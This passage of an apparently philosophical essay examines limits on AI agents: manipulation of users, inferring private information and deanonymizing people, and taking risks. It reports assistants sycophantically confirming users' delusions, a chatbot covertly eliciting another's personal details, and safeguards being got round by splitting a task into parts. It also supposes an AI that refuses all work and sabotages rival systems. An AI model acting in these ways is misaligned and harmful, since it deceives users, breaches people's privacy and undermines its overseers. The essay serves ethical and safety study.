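Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path. Taking the long path earns 1 point. Pushing the person into a river and taking the short path earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes him in. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if he were still standing there, so it takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because its objective doesn't reward keeping him in place.

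Their second test used simulated recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article, and treated the users' preferences as delicate. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed the simulated users' tastes, because the users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method removes the system's incentive to manipulate users, but it is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do much damage. Farquhar and colleagues give the example that a system that only tries to interest a user might still radicalise him if he finds radicalising content the most interesting.

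Designers have to specify several things by hand:

- a causal diagram showing what affects what, including how a person's beliefs and preferences affect the reward
- which parts of that diagram are delicate, which is partly a moral choice
- the default action or policy
- a way of estimating how the delicate state would have developed under the default

The last item is especially difficult because nobody can observe beliefs directly. Experiments alone generally can't determine effects over more than one step, so designers also need further assumptions or a simulation they trust. Choosing the default brings back the baseline problem. If the default is the answer that career assistants usually give, and that answer favours leaving, the method will treat the slant as natural.

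### How well current systems persuade

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute have tested how well AI systems persuade when instructed to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those after a chat unrelated to politics.

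| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's further advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

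The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. They couldn't tell why more claims persuade more people. A longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular listener, which sounds like legitimate persuasion. Listeners may also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong argument, in which case the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut.

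Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

The effects were large but mostly didn't last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect on donations. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the AI was following instructions to persuade them. The results therefore show what a company could do with such a system, but don't measure how often assistants try to change people's minds unprompted. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a separate experiment, closer to the pharmacist's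 case, in which agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs during everyday requests for advice.

### Influence in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by having AI models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition concerns outcomes, so it doesn't require the assistant to have intended or hidden anything.

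One study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values. Severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a hundred million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. When users handed over decisions or actions, the most common subject was personal relationships, followed by careers.

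The assistant rarely invented facts. Usually a user stated a belief, the assistant emphatically agreed, and the user built on that answer. In some conversations, the assistant "confirmed" that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who later regrets a message may never return to say so. But the classifiers also make mistakes, and the data cover only Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

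In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they thought supported human agency, using 500 simulated requests per behaviour. One model wrote the requests and another graded the answers. Two of the behaviours directly concern decisions.

In the "Avoid Value Manipulation" test, a simulated user holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, and has to choose between it and something conventional, such as money. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the money. The average score was 42%, and Anthropic's models scored lowest, at 25%. In the "Defer Important Decisions" test, the user asks the model to make a major choice, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. Anthropic's models scored highest, at 60%, and the average was 39%. A typical answer expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course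 of action.

A low score on the second test doesn't show that a model crossed a boundary, because the user asked for a decision and the model openly gave one, which the minimal standard allows. The requests were also artificial single messages, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as an objective measure of agency. The test is more useful for showing that a developer's models can be much better at avoiding one kind of influence than another.

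### Teaching, advice and welcome influence

Protecting people's decisions need not forbid teaching, because a person can consent to influence. Carroll and colleagues make this point against proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Their example is a person who asks a recommender system to help her learn more mathematics. A program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is useful only because it changes what she believes, but she knows what the program is for and wants it to work. Consent and openness also distinguish an honest careers adviser from the recruitment company's assistant.

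This reply works for most teaching and advice, but openness protects people less than it seems to. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found no drop in persuasive effect when messages were labeled as AI-generated. Even a user who knows who is trying to persuade her may be unable to check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

Consent fails when users welcome influence that misleads them. Sharma and colleagues examined over half a million conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of approving ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice and the transcript showed signs of regret. People seem to object to this influence once they notice its effects, but it is hard for them to notice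 that their own beliefs are false.

A man asks an assistant whether his colleagues are spying on him, and thanks it when it agrees that they are. He asked for its opinion and can see that it is giving one, but his consent is still defective because he wanted confirmation only if the story was true. His consent is not what Mill called "undeceived", even if the assistant did not intend to deceive him.

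It is harder to say what is wrong when someone hands over her choices without believing anything false. Some users in the Claude data asked what to do at every step of a relationship and sent the assistant's messages word for word. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as wrong in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. An assistant could be accused of paternalism if it refused to advise such a user for her own good, but if it did as she asked, it might gradually replace her judgement with its own.

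Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. But by then the system has already influenced them. If the pharmacist has spent a year hearing that hospital work was ruining her health, she may sincerely approve of the advice to leave. Her earlier answer is better evidence, provided she knew about the fee when she gave it.

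Companies can't expect training assistants on users' approval to solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, choosing the model's highest-scoring answers did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

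## Inferring private information

An AI agent can learn someone's secrets without opening her letters or lying to her, by reasoning from what she has said in public. Suppose a tenant posts on a gardening forum under a false name. Her landlord's AI agent may not read her mail, but it may read her posts, as anyone may, and it might work out from them who she is and that she is ill. Whether this crosses her boundary depends on whether the boundary protects only the places where she keeps information or also the facts themselves.

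### How small cues add up

Suppose a woman posts on an online forum but never says where she lives, how old she is or what illness she has. In one post she complains about waiting to make a hook turn, which drivers do mainly in Melbourne. In another she recalls that the Berlin Wall fell in her last year at school, which puts her in her mid-fifties. In a third she says she never goes out without glucose tablets, which suggests she has diabetes treated with insulin.

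Each cue fits thousands of people, but very few people fit all of them. Suppose the city has five million residents, half of them women, and one in eighty of those women is her age. That leaves about 31,000. If one person in a hundred takes insulin, and the traits are unrelated, about 310 remain. If she also mentions teaching the cello, which perhaps one person in a thousand does, the expected number falls to 0.3, so she is probably the only one. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a zip code, a birth date and a gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

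The hook turn example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-4 could name Melbourne from that one remark. The researchers tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They had first spent about 112 hours reading the profiles themselves and recording what they could infer about eight attributes, including location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess matched theirs 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched in 95.2% of cases. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%.

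These figures measure agreement with careful readers, who may sometimes have been wrong, and they leave out anything the readers were unsure about. The comments also came from communities where people were likely to reveal personal facts. The savings in time and money are perhaps more important than the accuracy. The models worked about 240 times faster than people at a hundredth of the price, so a budget that once covered profiling one person could now cover a hundred.

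Removing obvious clues helped only partly. After Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, dates, ages and names, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%, using hints such as regional slang. A chatbot can also draw out clues through conversation. In 224 simulated conversations, one copy of GPT-4 chatted pleasantly with another while secretly trying to learn the other's home, age and sex. The other was told not to reveal them, but the first still guessed right 59.2% of the time.

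### Naming accounts and placing photographs

By early 2026, AI agents could often work out a person's name from an anonymized profile. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a description of each user. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

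Lermen and colleagues also used interviews in which scientists had described their work to an AI. Anthropic had published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. For larger tests, the researchers replaced the agent with a fixed procedure that compared two sets of profiles.

| Task | Share of people matched correctly | Share of guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, agent with web search | 67% | 90% |
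| 33 interviewed scientists, agent with web search | 27% | 82%, judged by hand |
| Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn pages, fixed procedure | 45.1% | 99% |
| Reddit users across film communities, fixed procedure | 2.8% | 99% |

An older method, adapted to the third task, matched 0.1% of people at the same level of reliability. The film result shows that identification depends heavily on what people write, since opinions about films reveal less than years of talk about work. Lermen and colleagues also warn that people who link a forum account to their CV are easier to identify than most. Careful users of pseudonyms are therefore safer than the 67% suggests, but they can no longer count on a search for them being too much work.

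Models can also infer where a photograph was taken. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025), an agent that could see three views of a place beat the top tier of players of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, but adding image search nearly doubled GPT-4o's median error. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 located privacy-sensitive photographs far more accurately than non-experts.

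The evidence on how often models decline to make such inferences is weaker. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found refusal rates from 0% for Meta's models to 10.7% for Google's, and many of Google's refusals may have been reactions to subjects such as domestic violence. Those models are long out of date. In the 2026 test on scientists, the agent gave no name in 22 of 33 cases, but Lermen and colleagues counted refusals and failures together, so the refusal rate is unknown. Still, safeguards didn't reliably stop the agent, even though Lermen and colleagues didn't split the job into harmless-looking parts, as an earlier researcher had done to get round them.

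### Whether inferring can violate a right

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that the right to privacy consists of other rights. Course notes from Pomona College call this her simplifying hypothesis, since rights over property and the person would already protect everything people want a right to privacy for. For example, if you own a watch, others have a duty not to take it and, in her view, a duty not to look at it without your permission, which you give by wearing it in the street.

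On this view, an agent that reads a tenant's letters violates her right over the letters, but one that reasons from public posts uses nothing of hers without permission. Thomson denied that anyone violates a person's privacy by "simply knowing something" about him. She was mainly concerned with how people get information, but as Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy* explains, she accepted limits on its use when someone had agreed to them in order to get it, for instance by promising not to publish it. She conceded that there could be a right against publishing innocently acquired facts, but doubted that there usually was one.

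Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reply that nobody can waive a right by accident. They imagine Annabel, a famous actress who posts her genetic code online to promote medical research. She has a rare disorder that she wants to keep secret, and she doesn't know that an expert can detect it from the code. A researcher does so and tells the newspapers. Annabel did not choose to reveal her disorder when she published her code, so on their view he violates her right.

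They accept a surprising consequence of this view, which is that Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right if he met her at a party and made an effort to deduce her illness from her stories, even if he told nobody. They soften this by noting that people often can't help drawing a conclusion, and have no duty to avoid doing so in those cases. For example, a guest who tastes a friend's coq au vin may know at once that the friend didn't spend the summer training as a chef.

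Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite rule, that someone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever he likes from it. He models the rule on Nozick's theory of property, in which just steps from a just starting point lead to a just result. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this reveals that his kidneys are failing. Tom knows from a textbook that dialysis treats kidney failure, and draws the conclusion. Since Tom learned both facts legitimately, it is hard to see how his inference could violate Smith's right to privacy.

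Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view is too demanding. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain truck usually vote Republican, and that his neighbour Jones wants to keep his vote secret. On their view, if Tim couldn't help inferring Jones's vote from his truck, he would have some obligation to look away from it, or cover his ears when Jones talked about it.

This is a good objection to policing people's thoughts, but it has less force against restricting an AI. People have a strong interest in thinking freely. If an AI has no such interest, its designers can limit its reasoning without wronging it, and the remaining question is how much less useful it becomes to its users. Mainz's argument from legitimate steps also depends on inference being a legitimate step, which Rumbold and Wilson deny. In Nozick's theory, the owner agrees to each transfer, but Smith agreed only to reveal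 that he was on dialysis.

Mainz allows an exception for information obtained by deception. If Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew what the answer would reveal and knew that Smith did not, he might have obtained the information by deception, in which case the rule would no longer cover his inference. By the same reasoning, the chatbot that fished for its partner's home and age would have acted wrongly, even if it never told an outright lie.

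Private information about a person can sometimes be inferred even when that person has disclosed nothing. If Annabel shares her genetic code, for example, others can infer facts about her brother's. Munch and Mainz discuss cases like this in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*. Annabel can consent to publishing her own code, but it is hard to see how her consent could waive her brother's right over information about his health. If he has a right against such inferences, an AI cannot rely on the permission of whoever supplied the data.

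### The norms of a setting

According to Rumbold and Wilson, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum understands a right to privacy as a right to "contextual integrity", meaning that personal information should move only in ways that fit the norms of its setting. These norms depend on the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. Her account doesn't rely on dividing the world into private and public places.

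A diabetic who mentions her glucose tablets on a forum expects replies from other members. If an agent copies the remark into an insurer's file, the recipient and the purpose change, which may break the forum's norms even though the post was public.

In 2014 the charity Samaritans ran into a similar problem with an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of people its users followed and alerted the users to signs of suicidal thoughts, without telling or asking the people who wrote the tweets. Samaritans replied to privacy concerns by pointing out that all the data was public, but many people were angry, and the charity permanently withdrew the app nine days after launch.

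Contextual integrity explains this reaction better than Thomson's theory, but it is harder to apply to an inference that stays inside one system, because nobody sent the inferred fact to anyone. An AI would also need to know the norms of each setting, and people may not have agreed on any for a new kind of analysis. If profiling became so common that everyone expected it, a rule based on existing norms might permit it.

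### What exfiltration would count

Critch's measure of exfiltration counts information that leaves a person without passing through her actions. Writing a post is an action, so if an AI infers her illness from a post she wrote, the measure gives zero. A hospital X-ray counts as a leak even though she asked for it, because it picks up information directly from inside her body. The score would be the same if somebody X-rayed her in secret.

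As with infiltration, the number of bits doesn't show how much a leak matters. Learning whether someone has a rare illness provides far fewer bits on average than learning whether she prefers tea or coffee. If the measure counted everything an observer learns from her actions, it would include inferences, but also every ordinary conversation. Either way, someone still has to decide which leaks are wrong.

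### Inferring, storing, disclosing and acting

Suppose a tenant asks a landlord's AI agent, in three separate messages, when the lift will work again, whether a courier can leave refrigerated medicine at the door, and whether the plumber can avoid Thursdays because she spends them at the hospital. The agent concludes that she is seriously ill. The minimal standard can restrict some uses of that conclusion more easily than others.

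| Stage | What the agent does | What the standard can forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring | Concludes from the messages that she is ill | Searching for private facts that the task doesn't require |
| Storing | Writes "seriously ill" in her file | Keeping the conclusion after the task without her consent |
| Disclosing | Tells the landlord | Passing it on without her consent |
| Acting | Moves the lift repair forward, or advises against renewing her lease | Only acts that cross some other boundary |

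A ban on inferring private information would make an assistant almost useless. If someone asks what to cook for a friend who is fasting until sunset this month, the assistant should be able to guess that the friend is observing Ramadan. Keeping a secret also requires inference, because the landlord's agent has to recognise which details would reveal the tenant's illness before it can leave them out.

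Deliberate searching is easier to forbid because it is a separate act. The agent can understand the tenant's messages without looking for her forum account. But a ban on identifying pseudonymous accounts would also stop an agent from helping, for example, a woman who wants to find out who is sending her threats. It would also require rejecting Mainz's rule, at least for machines.

Disclosure fits the standard better, because the standard protects people's decisions, and whom to tell about an illness is the tenant's decision. When the agent tells the landlord, it makes that decision for her. If it only uses the inference to schedule the plumber and then discards it, she can still choose whether the landlord finds out. Rumbold and Wilson make a similar distinction with the example of a visitor who can't help seeing a private picture that its owner has carelessly left out, but who can still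 refrain from telling others what it shows.

A rule against disclosure hinders an assistant little, since it can usually ask permission first. But the agent cannot treat its owner as entitled to everything it works out. If the landlord asks why the lift repair suddenly became urgent, the agent should be able to say that a tenant needs the lift without saying why, though in a small building even that may identify her.

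Storage is a milder case because a note reveals nothing until someone reads it. But someone may read it later, even after the tenant has recovered. An agent loses almost nothing by deleting the note when the repair is finished. If a longer memory is useful, such as when an assistant remembers its own user's allergies, the user can consent to it.

The standard offers the least protection when someone acts on an inference. The landlord is entitled to decide whether to offer another lease, so refusing one because the tenant is ill crosses no boundary of hers, although discrimination law may forbid it. Using the inference to sway her own decisions could count as manipulation. But when others learn of an illness, people often most fear an unfavourable decision about a lease, a job or a loan, and the standard leaves much of that to other laws.

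### Reasonable inferences and EU law

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes a legal right to address this gap. It would apply to "high-risk" inferences, which damage someone's privacy or reputation, or which are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

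A landlord who screened tenants for illness would probably fail the second requirement even if every diagnosis were right. The third requirement matters because a test that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an employer screens 10,000 staff for an illness that 50 of them have, using a system that detects 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. It flags 45 people who are ill and 995 who are not, so about 96% of those flagged are healthy. Mainz's rule doesn't help the healthy people it flags, because he defends only correct inferences.

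This right goes beyond the minimal standard because it requires an explanation, not just restraint. But an organisation could avoid the duty to explain by not drawing high-risk inferences, so the right is more like a condition on a permitted act than a general duty to help.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data broadly enough that it could include inferences, and Article 9 sets stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. But Wachter and Mittelstadt called inferences "economy class" personal data. They found that people had weaker rights to see, correct or delete inferences about themselves than they had for data they had supplied, and that Article 9 gave too little protection against sensitive inferences. The European Court of Justice had treated data protection law mainly as a check on the data used in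 an analysis, so people who wanted to dispute the result had to rely on other laws.

The Court has since read Article 9 more broadly. In August 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian law that required some officials' declarations of interests to appear online. It held that publishing the name of an official's partner counts as processing sensitive data, because the name can indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, the stricter rules would also apply to a company whose AI inferred an illness that nobody had mentioned.

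Article 9 also has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The woman on the forum published the remark about her glucose tablets, but Thomson's followers disagree with Rumbold and Wilson about whether she also made her diabetes public. A company that wants to use the exception has to argue that she did.

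## Risk, side effects and externalities

When the landlord's agent opens a tenant's letter, it definitely crosses that tenant's boundary, but most acts only risk crossing someone's. If the agent sends an electrician to change a bulb on the stairs, for example, he might drop his ladder on somebody. Banning all such risks would leave the agent unable to act, so the minimal standard needs a rule about which risks it may take. Nozick looked for one in the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

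### Crossing first and paying afterwards

Nozick began by asking whether people may cross someone's boundary as long as they compensate her. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. He gave several reasons against generally allowing this.

One problem with letting an agent cross a boundary and pay compensation later is who gets the benefit. Suppose a landlord's AI agent could earn £1,000 by renting out a tenant's flat to a film crew for an afternoon, and the tenant would accept £200 for it. If the agent has to ask her, the two will settle on a price between those amounts. If it may let the crew in and pay later, it owes her £200 and the landlord keeps the other £800. Nozick thought this division of the gains unfair and arbitrary. A court could try to award the price they would have agreed on, but the best way to discover that price is to let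 them negotiate.

Fear is another reason to prohibit some attacks rather than allow them with compensation. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the victim did rather well. But if a stranger said he might break the man's arm next month and pay him $2,000 for it, the man would spend the month afraid. Compensating victims does nothing for everyone else who fears being attacked. Buying the victims' silence wouldn't help either, because people would still know that the system allowed such attacks. Nozick thought that many people would not have this fear about someone borrowing their car and fully compensating them. Tenants might well have it about an agent that could read anyone's letters and quietly send a cheque.

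Compensation is also a weak deterrent when the culprit often escapes detection. Suppose a crossing earns £1,000, and the landlord has to pay £3,000 in compensation and costs if people trace it to the agent, which happens only one time in ten. The expected gain is £900 and the expected cost is £300.

Nozick didn't want to forbid every boundary crossing without prior consent. People would then face punishment for accidents, and consent is sometimes impossible or very expensive to get. The person affected may be in a monastery under a vow of silence, or nobody may be able to tell in advance who the victim will be. In such cases he thought it might be enough to compensate the victim afterwards, provided the act didn't frighten people and did enough good. He admitted he had no precise principle for deciding how much good was enough.

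Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick implicitly treats natural rights as restricted rather than absolute. Allowing people to cross a boundary if they pay compensation does look like a retreat from side constraints. An AI agent has less need of this exception than the people in Nozick's account, because it can write to forty tenants in a second and so can rarely claim that asking for consent was impractical.

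### Nozick's search for a cut-off

Under one natural rule, an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) reaches a set value. The cut-off probability would then be lower for graver harms. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way to choose the value. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a penny of expected harm is enough, then a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing £1,000 of damage is also a violation, and the electrician must stay at home. If the value is higher, the rule permits small thefts. Nozick thought a better theory might draw the line by something other than probability, but he knew of no satisfactory one.

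He listed three ways a society could treat a risky act. It could forbid the act, allow it if the agent compensates the people whose boundaries the act actually crosses, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone the act puts at risk. Compensating everyone at risk seemed fairer than letting people impose risks on one another, but working out and making all those payments would be very cumbersome.

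The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, because each gains the freedom to do the same. Nozick objected that a child who dies from such a risk never received a comparable benefit. This arrangement also suits AI agents poorly, because a tenant who uses no agent bears the risks of her landlord's agent and imposes none in return.

Forbidding a risky act can be unfair too. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and in a society that depends on cars a ban would seriously disadvantage him. Nozick proposed that people who forbid someone an ordinary and important activity because it is especially dangerous when he does it must compensate him for the disadvantage. By similar reasoning, a town that banned self-driving cars for its own safety might owe a blind resident her taxi fares.

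### Ten thousand acts a day

Suppose designers pick a cut-off anyway and allow any act with at most a one-in-a-million chance of crossing a boundary. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one crossing in *n* acts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

An agent that takes 10,000 acts a day, each at the limit, gives these results:

| Period | Acts | Chance of at least one crossing | Expected crossings |
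|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10,000 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| Thirty days | 300,000 | about 26% | 0.3 |
| One year | 3.65 million | about 97% | 3.65 |
| One day, with 1,000 such agents | 10 million | over 99.99% | 10 |

A person who took twenty such risks a day would have less than a 1% chance of crossing someone's boundary in a year. The cut-off looks strict because people judge it by how often humans act.

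The chances of different crossings may not be independent, since one fault in the program could cause every crossing. In that case, the agent might go years without a crossing and then commit thousands in a week. The expected number of crossings stays the same, but a long record without crossings would be weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

To hold the yearly chance of a crossing to 1%, designers would have to limit the chance for each act to about one in 363 million, which is far too small to measure for most everyday acts. They could instead cap the agent's total risk for the year and let it divide that risk among its acts as it likes. An agent that reached the cap by November would then have to stop working, however safe its remaining tasks were. A landlord could get around the cap by starting a second agent with its own cap, so a single cap would have to cover all the agents he runs.

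### Five requirements and how they conflict

D'Alessandro reports five requirements for a theory of duties under risk, which the philosopher Mitchell Barrington set out in an unpublished paper. A correct theory would:

- forbid acts with a high enough probability of violating a duty, whatever the consequences
- let good consequences justify sufficiently small risks
- tell agents to minimise how severe their violations are
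- remain sensitive to small probabilities
- put higher-ranking duties before lower-ranking considerations.

The easiest way to permit small risks is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero, but the agent then ignores how much harm an unlikely outcome would do. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, give the example of someone about to press a button that brings her a modest benefit and has a chance of killing one person that is just below the cut-off. She then learns that the button would kill a million people, rather than one, if the unlikely outcome occurred. She clearly ought to think again, but the rule gives her no reason to.

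A limit on probability can also conflict with minimising severity. A limit of 1% forbids a 10% chance of opening the wrong person's letter but permits a 0.5% chance of killing her. If duties are ranked instead, with the duty not to kill above everything else, and every risk of killing counts, then no benefit can justify even a small risk of killing someone. The agent couldn't send an engineer across town to mend the heating, because he might run someone over on the way.

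*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) tries to reconcile these demands by rounding. The agent multiplies the seriousness of each possible violation by its probability, adds the results, and rounds the total to the nearest step. It then chooses the act with the best rounded score, breaking ties by ordinary costs and benefits.

For example, suppose one killing counts as 1 and scores are rounded in steps of 0.01. A 0.1% chance of killing one person scores 0.001, which rounds to zero, so the agent may take the risk for a good reason. A 0.1% chance of killing a million people scores 1,000, so the agent rejects it if anything better is available. The method also helps when every option carries a serious risk. Two options with almost the same risk will usually round to the same score, so the agent can choose the one that does more good. A rule of always taking the smaller risk would give up any benefit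 for a trivial gain in safety.

Rounding is still applied to each act separately. If a thousand acts each have an independent 0.1% chance of killing someone, each risk rounds to zero, although together the acts have about a 63% chance of causing a death. Barrington notices this problem and suggests finer rounding for an agent that has already taken risks. That works much like a budget, so designers would again have to decide whether copies of an agent share it. The size of the rounding step also depends on context, which leaves Nozick's question about the cut-off unanswered.

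### The paralysis argument

All these rules concern risks that an agent can foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that unforeseeable effects create a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many ordinary acts, such as driving to the supermarket, slightly change the timing of other people's days. A few milliseconds can affect which sperm fertilises an egg, so different people come to exist.
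2. Those people and their descendants will harm some people and help others. They will cause some fatal car crashes, for instance, and prevent others. Over time these effects matter far more than the groceries.
3. The driver has no reason to expect more harm than benefit from them.
4. The harms and benefits still don't cancel out, because on common non-consequentialist views the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons to provide equal benefits.
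5. If the driver stays at home, other harms will happen, but she will only have allowed them. The reasons against allowing harm are weaker.
6. She should therefore do as little as possible.

They compare the trip to shaking a box containing a pair of enchanted dice. The player wins a dollar for shaking it, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. Most people who accept a constraint against killing would leave the box alone.

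MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion is absurd and use it to challenge the views that lead to it. They suggest that the best way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future. The forum post *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* objects that, by their own reasoning, any act that makes a long human future more likely is almost certainly forbidden. The objection seems right, since a longer future contains more people who will do harm.

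The argument applies especially to a widely used AI. According to MacAskill and Mogensen, an act has probably changed a conception once it alters the timing of about 700,000 days in people's lives. One shopping trip may fall short of that, but an assistant with a million daily users could reach it every day.

D'Alessandro asks what an AI would do if it accepted the argument. It might refuse to work or switch itself off, and its makers would then probably replace it with a system that had fewer scruples. If it foresaw this, it might sabotage the development of other capable systems before it shut down. The minimal standard forbids the sabotage, but an AI that obeyed the standard by never acting would be useless.

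MacAskill and Mogensen use the example of an arms dealer to argue that an action can be wrong even when the harm comes through someone else's choices, as the crash comes through the later driver's. It seems wrong for the dealer to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even though other people will fire them and the dictator will buy them elsewhere if the dealer refuses. The minimal standard must also count such indirect harm, because an agent could otherwise do its damage through people it hired or supplied.

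Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a narrower exemption. If an act doesn't raise anyone's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, the remote effects of a shopping trip are as likely to save any given person as to kill her, so they give the driver no special reason to stay at home. D'Alessandro thinks this is the correct response.

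MacAskill and Mogensen had already discussed a similar reply, using the example of an ambulance with an AI on board. The AI disables the brakes whenever the ambulance must run over a pedestrian to save a larger number of patients. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so everyone's prospects improve when the town buys the ambulance. They still think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

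One answer is to apply the test again when the AI is about to hit someone. By then a particular pedestrian is in the road, and disabling the brakes raises her risk enormously. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that no morally responsible agent makes a decision at that moment, but this matters less for the minimal standard, which applies to the machine whether or not it is morally responsible. With this addition, the exemption seems to prevent paralysis without permitting the ambulance case.

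It doesn't settle the foreseeable risks, because sending the electrician does slightly raise the risk to anyone on the stairs. But assessing the risk to each person is better than assessing each act. A comment on *Mogensen and MacAskill the paralysis argument*, another forum post, proposes limits on the foreseeable effects on each person, with soft thresholds that could depend on the benefits. If the agent that causes an average of 3.65 crossings a year spreads the risk evenly over a million customers, each customer's yearly chance of a crossing is less than four in a million. If it works in a building with forty tenants, each tenant's chance is about 9%, but a limit per act would treat both cases the same.

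### Smoke and other pollution

An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who took no part in it and did not agree to it. Pollution is the standard example. Suppose the landlord's agent runs a diesel generator in the courtyard because it is cheaper than buying electricity, and the smoke drifts into the flats. The smoke is certain to enter the tenants' homes and lungs without their consent, so the agent is crossing their boundaries, not just taking a small chance of doing so.

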